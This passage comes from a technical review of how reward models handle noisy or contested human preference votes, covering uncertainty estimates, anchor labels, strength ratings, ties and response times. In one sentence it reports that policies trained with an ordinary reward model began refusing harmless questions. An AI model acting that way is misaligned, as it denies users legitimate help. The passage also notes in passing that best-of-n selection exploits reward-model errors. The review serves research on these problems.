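| 4 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 38% |

Collecting a hundred times as many votes cuts the standard error of the estimated reward gap to a tenth but leaves the split among annotators unchanged. The standard error is also no larger on the noisy prompts, so it can't be used to find contested pairs.

*Bayesian* methods represent this kind of uncertainty by keeping a probability for each possible reward function and updating it as labels arrive. Large networks have too many parameters to do this exactly, so engineers often train an *ensemble*, several reward models that differ only in random details, and measure how much their rewards vary. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute the variation to small datasets and to training that stops after one or two passes. To save computation, they trained ten output layers on top of one frozen network. This captures only part of the uncertainty,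 because all ten layers share the frozen network's errors.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate confidence intervals for rewards directly. Their model also includes unequal noise, but the noise depends on the annotator rather than the prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ(x) × (r_A − r_B))

Here x lists an annotator's traits, such as age or experience with chatbots, and a larger λ(x) means more consistent choices. Votes can't fix the unit of λ either, so Liu and colleagues set it by convention, giving one part of λ a known value. In their main experiment, they fix the first trait's weight at 1. Because λ depends only on the annotator, this approach also assumes that all prompts are equally hard to judge. If everyone guesses on a legal question, the learned reward gap between its answers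 still shrinks.

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from a project with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. People who were somewhat familiar with language models chose more consistently than the baseline group, and those unsure whether they had ever used one chose less consistently. Fluent English had only a slight effect. λ measures how well a person's choices follow one shared reward, although Liu and colleagues describe it as rationality or expertise. A group with unusual tastes would get a low λ even if its members chose with great care.

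In simulations, the intervals narrowed with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. The average width of a parameter's interval fell from 2.5 with 200 comparisons to 1.3 with 600, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. On real responses, the intervals were often wide. Two film reviews had rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so it was unclear from the data which review was better.

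Liu and colleagues then changed best-of-n selection to choose the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest reward. A separate reward model scored these choices higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, across four versions of the procedure and five values of n. The gains were small, around 1 or 2% for the basic version. When n rose from 40 to 128, the basic version's scores fell by about 50 points, from nearly 300, with or without the lower bound. The lower bound evidently did little to stop the selection from exploiting errors in the reward model.

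### One number for both kinds of uncertainty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to capture both kinds with one network in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their model, PURM, gives each response's reward a mean and a spread, as the Gaussian model does, but keeps the logistic function. It draws a reward for each response, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference, and averages over all possible draws.

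Doubling every mean and spread does change the predictions, because the logistic step has a fixed unit, but the mean difference and spread can still trade off within a pair. A mean difference of 1 with no spread predicts 73%, and so does a mean difference of 2 when the reward difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The researchers explain that during training, a label that agrees with the model's ranking pushes the spreads down, and one that contradicts it pushes them up. When the votes are split, the spread therefore settles where it balances the mean difference, which the votes don't determine.

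PURM doesn't use the spread itself as its measure of uncertainty. It uses the overlap between two reward distributions,

√(2σ_Aσ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) × exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(σ_A² + σ_B²)))

averaged over many other responses in the data. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that lie far apart. Sun, Cheng and colleagues argue that a wide distribution can still be reliable if it is far from all the others. But most of the others belong to different prompts. Adding 5 to every reward on one prompt changes no predicted vote on it, yet it can move those rewards away from the rest and make them look more certain.

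To test sensitivity to disagreement, the researchers reversed a growing share of the labels throughout the training data. PURM's average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should. The uncertainty of a five-model ensemble and of a Bayesian ensemble didn't follow this pattern. Ensembles measure uncertainty caused by missing data, and reversing labels doesn't remove any data, but the researchers still count this result against the ensembles.

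A model with the same fixed spread for every response could also have passed this test, because the overlap rises whenever noisier labels push rewards together. If all spreads are 1, for example, shrinking a reward gap from 2 to 0.5 raises the overlap from 0.61 to 0.97. The reversed labels were also spread over the whole dataset. The test therefore shows that PURM detects the overall amount of noise, but not that it can distinguish noisy prompts from clear ones.

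In a second test, on unfamiliar material, PURM was less certain about mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese than about ordinary chat, while the ensembles were about equally certain about all of them. PURM's uncertainty is therefore useful for spotting texts outside the training data. But an engineer can't tell from a high uncertainty score whether to collect more labels or accept that people disagree.

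### Shrinking contested rewards twice

Engineers mostly want these estimates to make policy training more cautious. Banerjee and Gopalan's stricter KL penalty for uncertain rewards amounts to dividing each reward by its variance. That makes sense for variance between ensemble members, which shrinks as data accumulate, but not for disagreement among annotators, which has already shrunk the Bradley–Terry reward.

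Suppose an engineer correctly estimates the noise scale of each of the three prompts and uses its square as the variance. The true gap is 2 on each prompt, β is 0.5, and the two responses start out equally likely.

| Noise scale | Learned gap | Gap after dividing by the variance | Better response, ordinary penalty | Better response, adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98% | 98% |
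| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 88% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 73% | 52% |

The noise scale now counts three times, once in the learned gap and twice in the variance, so the policy learns almost nothing on the muddled prompt. If a mean–variance model could recover the true gap of 2, one correction for noise could still be applied, but dividing that gap by the noise scale would give back the Bradley–Terry gap. Because the votes don't determine the reward's unit, an engineer can't tell how much of the noise the mean already reflects.

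Subtracting a penalty works differently. PURM's adjusted reward is

reward − w × uncertainty

where w sets the strength of the penalty. If both responses to a prompt are equally uncertain, the same amount comes off each and the gap doesn't change. The penalty matters when one response is more divisive than the other. Suppose a blunt answer has a mean reward 1 higher than a bland one, but a spread of 2 against 0.5. Subtracting half of each spread reduces the gap to 0.25, and subtracting the whole spread makes the bland answer win by 0.5.

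PURM's overlap measure can bring back the second shrinkage even when all spreads are equal. Suppose typical responses have a reward of 0, every spread is 1, and the worse response on each prompt is typical. The better response has a reward of 2 and an overlap of 0.61 on the clear prompt, and a reward of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.97 on the muddled prompt. With w = 10, the value that Sun, Cheng and colleagues use, the adjusted gaps are 5.9 and 0.8, so the clear prompt's gap goes from four times the muddled one's to more than seven times. Real rewards won't line up so neatly, but the measure favors responses whose rewards are far from the others, and such responses are rarer where noise has compressed the rewards.

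Results are mixed on whether such penalties help on average. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had an AI judge compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With PURM, the win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps, against 49.1% after 640 steps with an ordinary reward model. Policies trained with the ordinary model had begun to refuse harmless questions, such as how much alcohol a person can drink per day. The penalty's strength mattered greatly, and with w = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. In best-of-n tests, Fang and colleagues also got better results by scoring each response at a low percentile of its predicted rewards, though their model had extra labels to determine the spread.

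Banerjee and Gopalan's cautious method did worse on average. They trained 40 small policies with it and another set with ordinary PPO, adjusting β so that both sets moved equally far from the reference model. When scored by a larger reward model, the cautious policies averaged 0.22, the ordinary ones 0.34, and the reference 0.19. The cautious policies' scores varied much less, which the researchers present as lower risk, but their average was barely above the reference's. If the scores are roughly normal, the reported variances imply that about 39% of the cautious policies fell below the reference's average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. None of these experiments measured contested prompts separately, so they don't show how often the second shrinkage happens in practice.

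An ensemble of mean–variance models could in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The average of the members' spreads would estimate annotator disagreement, and the variation between their means would estimate uncertainty from limited data. Engineers could then apply the penalty only to the latter. But if the members learn rewards on different scales, their means will differ even when they predict exactly the same votes.

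## Extra measurements that can fix the scale

Votes do not determine the unit of reward on any prompt. Enlarging the reward gaps that noise has shrunk therefore requires a second kind of measurement, with a unit that stays the same across prompts.

### Two quality thresholds

An *anchor label* records whether a response, judged alone, passes a fixed standard. Fang and colleagues use two standards, which could be "acceptable" and "excellent". Suppose people's impressions of a response follow a normal curve with mean μ and spread s, and the standards sit at τ_1 and τ_2 on the reward scale. The shares of judgments that pass the two standards are

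p_1 = Φ((μ − τ_1) / s) and p_2 = Φ((μ − τ_2) / s)

Let z_1 and z_2 be the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to these shares, so that μ − τ_1 = s z_1 and μ − τ_2 = s z_2. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ, which gives

s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and μ = τ_1 + s z_1

In an earlier example, two medical answers and two birthday greetings got the same votes, although the true gap was 2 for the medical answers and 0.5 for the greetings. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1 and the worse response in each pair has a mean of 0. The better medical answer has a mean of 2 and a spread of 4, and the better greeting has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1. Both pass the lower standard 69% of the time, so the lower standard alone does not distinguish them. But the medical answer passes the upper standard 60% of the time and the greeting only 31%. For the medical answer,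 z_1 is 0.5 and z_2 is 0.25, so the spread is 1/(0.5 − 0.25) = 4 and the mean is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

This works only if the two standards are equally far apart on every prompt. If they are half as far apart on medical prompts as the engineer assumes, the means and spreads for those prompts will be twice as large as they should be. Anchor labels also depend on how harsh a judge is. Comparisons avoid this problem, which affected the psychiatrists' ratings.

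Measuring a wide spread directly takes many judgments. Only about 9% of judgments of the medical answer fall between the two standards, which is two or three out of 25. A network can pool judgments of similar responses, as it does with votes.

### Anchors from outside models

Fang and colleagues derived anchor labels from model scores instead of asking people for them. They scored every response with an outside model and set the two standards at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. One set of scores came from a Skywork reward model, and two came from DeepSeek language models, which rated each response on six qualities, including factual correctness and clarity. The researchers then trained mean–variance reward models on the votes and anchor labels together.

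| Reward model trained on MultiPref | RewardBench, 3B model | RewardBench, 8B model | PPE-P, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 69.0% | 59.9% |
| Mean–variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-Pro | 78.4% | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-Flash | 80.4% | 83.1% | 61.0% |

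The gains on RewardBench are large, but they don't carry over to PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences. Among the 3B models, Bradley–Terry with soft labels ranked 59.3% of PPE-P pairs correctly, compared with 58.2% for the version with DeepSeek-Flash anchors and 56.3% for another anchored version. The anchored 8B models did not score lower than Bradley–Terry, but the anchors improved the mean–variance model by at most 0.4 points.

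Much of this pattern could come from the models copying their teachers' judgments. Skywork ranks 93.1% of RewardBench pairs correctly, and the two DeepSeek judges 86.1% and 81.7%, so a weaker model could improve by learning to reproduce their rankings. On PPE-P, the DeepSeek judges score 59.3% and 57.6%, no better than the 3B Bradley–Terry model, and the models trained with their anchors gained little or nothing there. However, after training on HelpSteer3, the 3B model with DeepSeek-Flash anchors reached 83.8% on RewardBench, above both its teacher and the Bradley–Terry model's 79.4%, which is evidence against copying as the explanation.

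The missing control is a model that learns from the same anchor labels but uses one fixed spread for every response. If that model improved as much, the benefit would come from the outside models' knowledge rather than from separating quality from noise.

These anchors also don't measure disagreement between judges, because each response got a single automated score and both of its labels came from that score. The spread that a network learns from them instead reflects how hard the outside model's score is to predict from the text. The derivation above uses no votes, so the anchors alone determine the mean, the spread and the unit, and an outside model that supplies the anchors also sets the unit. Skywork is a particularly problematic source because, as a reward model trained on preference pairs, it may itself have a different unit on every prompt.

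The method works when its assumption holds. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, the anchor labels came from the same kind of noisy impressions as the votes, and the anchored model recovered both means and spreads. It still outperformed the unanchored model when the researchers corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

A measured spread lets an engineer score a response cautiously, using a low percentile of its predicted rewards, such as the 10th (μ − 1.28s), instead of the mean. When Fang and colleagues used different percentiles to pick the best of several responses, lower percentiles led to better choices, as judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model. The policies they trained by PPO with anchored reward models also kept their scores, while the score of the policy trained with the unanchored mean–variance model declined. Both results suggest that the spreads are useful, but this could be because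 they flag unusual text, not because they measure human disagreement.

With human judges, anchors would show how widely opinions of a response vary, but not whether the variation comes from carelessness or taste. They wouldn't help when judges lack the knowledge to spot a mistake, because those judges will pass the wrong answer at both standards.

### Two ways to use preference strength

Many annotators already report how much better the preferred response is. Khorasani and colleagues combine these reports with a learned scale for each prompt. Let G be the policy's implicit reward gap in favour of the response that annotators preferred, q(x) the prompt's scale, and m a required margin of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They propose two losses:

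advantage-only: −log σ(G / q(x) − m)

whole-residual: −log σ((G − m) / q(x))

Without the margin, both losses become −log σ(G / q(x)). If q(x) were the true noise scale, fitting the vote shares with this loss would make G / q(x) equal the standardized gap, so G would equal the true gap. For a muddled prompt with a noise scale of 4 and a true gap of 2, the fitted G would be 2.

The two losses define "better" differently. Suppose the margin for "better" is 2, and an annotator gives that label on a prompt with a scale of 2. In the advantage-only loss, the margin is a multiple of the noise, so the label corresponds to a reward gap above 4. In the whole-residual loss, the margin is an amount of reward, so the label corresponds to a gap above 2 whatever the scale is. A larger scale only makes the whole-residual loss less sensitive near the margin.

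Only the whole-residual loss can reveal the scale. Doubling G and q(x) together does not change the advantage-only loss, just as with plain votes. Strength ratings can therefore reveal the scale only if annotators say "much better" when a difference is large in itself, rather than large compared with the noise. Khorasani and colleagues found that stronger preferences in HelpSteer3 were easier to reproduce, which fits both interpretations.

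### When margins reveal the scale

Even if margins are amounts of reward, they don't always determine the scale. Take three responses to one prompt, a, b and c, with annotators preferring a to b, b to c, and a to c. The true gaps have to add up, so G_ab + G_bc − G_ac = 0. Write t for the quantity (G − m)/q that goes into the logistic function. Combining the three comparisons in the same way cancels the unknown gaps:

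t_ab + t_bc − t_ac = −(m_ab + m_bc − m_ac) / q

If all three labels say "slightly better", the margins on the right combine to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With true gaps of 2, 1 and 3 and a scale of 2, the three values of t are 0.5, 0 and 1. They combine to 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which recovers the scale of 2. But if the label for a over c were "better", the margins would combine to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and any scale would fit.

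Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the scale is identifiable unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between two of those numbers. A single comparison of two different responses always allows such an assignment. Even perfect strength labels would allow it, because if every margin equalled the true reward gap, the rewards themselves would be such numbers. The method therefore depends on labels that are too coarse or inconsistent to fit any such assignment, while the theorem treats the margins as known exactly.

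In the training data, the condition holds for none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Eleven of those 12 contain the same pair of responses with two different strength labels, and the other has a loop of comparisons like the one in the example. Even for these 12 prompts, the theorem assumes that the values of t are known, and the labels don't provide them.

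### Learning the scale from similar prompts

A prompt's scale can almost never be determined from that prompt alone, so Khorasani and colleagues fit one small network that predicts the scale from a summary of the prompt. They first split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. They then use each pilot to compute reward gaps for the group left out of its training. The network raises the scale where these gaps tend to fall short of the margins and lowers it where they tend to exceed them. The network keeps every scale between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1. Finally, they freeze the network and train the final policy.

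A policy's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, or word fragments, so the reward gaps between responses vary more when the responses vary more in length. Khorasani and colleagues prove that this alone can give two prompts different scales, even if their margins and gaps per token are identical. Their best method therefore divides each response's implicit reward by its length before comparing it with the margin.

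To test whether the learned scale matters, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with this method and again with the scale fixed at 1. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, judged by a Skywork reward model, the learned-scale policy won 65.3% of comparisons with an ordinary DPO policy, and the fixed-scale policy won 56.6%. The learned-scale policy won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the fixed-scale policy (95% interval 54.3 to 61.0%). On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-corrected scores were 21.6% for the learned scale and 17.8% for the fixed scale. The researchers trained each policy only once.

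The learned scale evidently helps the policy, but Khorasani and colleagues warn that it may reflect the difficulty of the task or errors in the pilots as well as noise. Another of their experiments shows that a better policy is weak evidence that a method has found the noisy prompts. They trained a network to predict how much annotators' strength ratings varied, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation. When they used these predictions to set the prompt scales for a 1-billion-parameter policy, it still won 54.4% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts. The scale learned from the pilots' gaps, without the correction for length, won 55.9%, and margins with a fixed scale won 50.6%.

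The fitting procedure can also create false differences in scale. Khorasani and colleagues show that two prompts can get different scales even when their gaps exceed the margins by the same amount. In an earlier version that trained the scale together with the policy, nearly all the scales rose to the upper limit of 2 because dividing by a larger number lowered the loss. Hess and Rose's warning about random scale applies here, since extra flexibility can improve a fit without measuring noise.

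The method needs no new labels where annotators already report how strong their preferences are, but it requires training five extra policies. It can't distinguish careless annotators from ones with opposed tastes. It also uses a single scale per prompt, so it shrinks or enlarges all of that prompt's reward gaps together.

### Weighting strong preferences more heavily

Wang and colleagues compared two simpler uses of strength, with no prompt scale. One subtracts the margin from the reward gap, as above. The other, which they call *scaled Bradley–Terry*, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength:

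−m × log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Scaled Bradley–Terry counts a "much better" label as much as three "slightly better" labels. Reward models trained from scratch with the ordinary loss and with the margin loss both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, while the one trained with scaled Bradley–Terry scored 92.7. The corresponding versions of DPO hardly differed, scoring between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

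This weighting could help when tastes differ. In an earlier example, 60% of annotators valued response A above B by 2 and the other 40% valued B above A by 4, so A won 53.6% of the votes although B had the higher average value. Suppose annotators mark "better" when they vote for A and "much better" when they vote for B. The weighted votes are then 0.536 × 2 = 1.07 for A and 0.464 × 3 = 1.39 for B, so the learned gap changes from +0.14 to −0.26 and B gets the higher reward. The weighting assumes that "much better" means the same amount to everyone, so an annotator who always exaggerates gains influence.

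Wang and colleagues did not test this case. They merged the individual ratings into one label per pair and removed the most disputed pairs before training.

The weighting may worsen the problem on noisy prompts. If unsure annotators tend to choose "slightly better", the loss gives their prompts less weight, and a network that shares its parameters across prompts will learn even less from them. For a single pair with equally strong votes on both sides, the weight cancels and does not change the shrunken gap.

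### Ties and graded labels

An option to call a tie may be the cheapest useful addition. A model by the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper from 1967 assumes that annotators report a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold k. With a noise scale of q and a true gap of Δ, the chances of the two other answers are

P(A better) = σ((Δ − k) / q) and P(B better) = σ((−Δ − k) / q)

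If k is known, these are two equations for the two unknowns. With k = 1, the medical answers and the birthday greetings get quite different labels.

| Annotator's answer | Medical answers (gap 2, noise 4) | Birthday greetings (gap 0.5, noise 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Better response preferred | 56% | 38% |
| Tie | 12% | 44% |
| Worse response preferred | 32% | 18% |

Careful readers can see that the greetings are nearly equal, while tired readers of the medical answers rarely see a tie. Categories such as "slightly better" add more thresholds and can be used the same way. Zhang and colleagues' reward model with fixed bands for each label, described in the previous section, relied on this.

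The thresholds must be the same on every prompt. If annotators find the medical answers so tiring that they call a tie whenever the perceived difference is below 4, the percentages in the two columns become identical. Khorasani and colleagues also note that thresholds that vary freely between prompts can absorb any change in scale.

Opposed tastes can also distort this model's estimate of the noise scale. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A by 4, the other half prefer B by 4, and everyone judges carefully, with a noise scale of 1. Only 4% of answers are ties, and the model fits the split with a noise scale of about 12. Few ties and an even split are a good sign that a pair is contested, but the cause could be firm convictions or guesswork.

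Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use graded labels in a way that loses this information. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, they turn each label into a training target, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. They assume that the labels average out to the true share of people who prefer the response. They prove that graded labels and binary votes then have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data both lead to the same reward gaps, with the same shrinkage. If ties count as half a vote for each side, the medical answers in the table average 0.62 and the greetings 0.60, which hides nearly all of the difference between them.

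Graded labels are more efficient here because each label varies less around the true share. Liu and colleagues simulated labels with a strong reward model and used them to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It ranked 76.7% of RewardBench pairs correctly after training on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. Liu and colleagues reject the Rao–Kupper model as needlessly complicated because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. That is reasonable if only the ranking matters, but its extra threshold makes ties informative about noise.

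Existing datasets often lack this information, and training methods often discard it. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no tie option, so that they could not avoid choosing. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers collected four levels of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

### Response times

How long an annotator takes to decide also contains information about the reward gap. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a stopping point at +a for response A or −a for response B. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a rate v, which stands for the true gap. The noise affects both the choices and the times, but it cancels in the ratio

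(share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time = v / a

The medical answers and the greetings both split 62 to 38. If the stopping points are the same for both, the average decision takes a quarter as long on the medical answers as on the greetings, because noisier evidence reaches a stopping point sooner. The ratio then correctly gives the medical answers four times the gap of the greetings.

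Response times identify the scale only if annotators demand the same amount of evidence on every prompt, and tired annotators probably demand less. Suppose the evidence is equally noisy for both pairs, but annotators demand a quarter as much of it on the medical answers. If the vote is still 62 to 38, the ratio would put the medical gap at 16 times the other one, when it is really four times. Response times are easy to record, but they also include reading time, which may be difficult to remove. An annotator may need minutes to read two long answers and only a second to choose between them.

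The simple ratio doesn't solve the problem of opposed tastes either, because it weights each person's preference by the time they take, and people with strong preferences decide quickly. If 60% prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 4, the average preference is −0.4, but the ratio is +0.22, which still favours A (assuming a = 1 and noise that gives the usual logistic vote shares). Echenique and colleagues argue that response times can help with varied groups, but doing so requires more than these two averages.

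### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the unit of reward can differ from prompt to prompt. Sun and colleagues, who had argued that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, see no theoretical reason for this restriction. They propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts.

Comparing answers to different prompts could reveal which prompts are noisier. Suppose annotators' impressions have a spread of 1 on a clear prompt and 4 on a muddled one, and the clear prompt's two answers are 2 apart. In a direct comparison, those answers differ by 2/√(1² + 1²), or 1.41 standard deviations. If annotators instead compare each of them with the same answer to the muddled prompt, replacing the worse clear answer with the better one shifts the result by only 2/√(1² + 4²), or 0.49 standard deviations. The true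 difference of 2 cancels in the ratio of these two numbers, so we can calculate from the ratio that the muddled prompt's spread is four times the clear one's. Thurstone's method compares every specimen with every other, and this approach extends it to prompts.

Sun and colleagues focused on a different benefit of comparisons across prompts. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should identify the better one more often. In one of their examples, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. They prove that, for quality distributions that are symmetric with a single peak, comparisons across prompts are correct on average at least as often as comparisons within a prompt. But the proof assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the difference in reward, in the same way for every prompt, so it doesn't cover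 noise that varies by prompt.

People may not be able to make comparisons across prompts, such as judging whether a decent poem is better than a mediocre explanation of a tax rule. Annotators would need a common standard, such as how well each answer serves the person who asked, and they would have to read two prompts instead of one. If they can apply such a standard, engineers would gain evidence about stakes, which no other method here provides. For example, annotators could say whether a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film release date. These comparisons mainly address carelessness and difficulty, and they don't give annotators missing knowledge or reconcile their tastes.

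### Measuring annotators' competence

When annotators lack knowledge, correcting the scale requires information about the annotators themselves. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes much of the error in learned rewards to annotators' cognitive biases and lack of knowledge or time. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well each annotator's choices are likely to match their true preferences. In an experiment where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

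A simple model of this kind multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's competence, c, like the model with annotator-dependent noise in the previous section. Annotators with a competence of 0 are guessing, and their votes have no effect on the learned rewards. Engineers could estimate c by adding test pairs with planted errors of known seriousness to the dataset. The test pairs fix the unit if annotators are equally competent on real prompts on the same subject. Experts have to write the test pairs but don't have to judge every pair in the dataset.

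In the number theory example, 30% of annotators were informed and the rest were swayed by better writing. The correct answer's learned gap was 0.04, compared with 1.5 if only informed annotators had voted. If engineers give informed annotators a competence of 1 and the others 0.25, the gap rises to about 0.9. It doesn't reach 1.5, because the uninformed annotators consistently favour the wrong answer and the model still treats their votes as weak evidence of quality. Setting their competence on this subject to 0 would restore the full gap.

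Competence tests need questions with right answers. If a test includes a question of taste, such as which of two poems is better, annotators who disagree with the test's author will look incompetent, and the model will give their votes less weight on every similar prompt.
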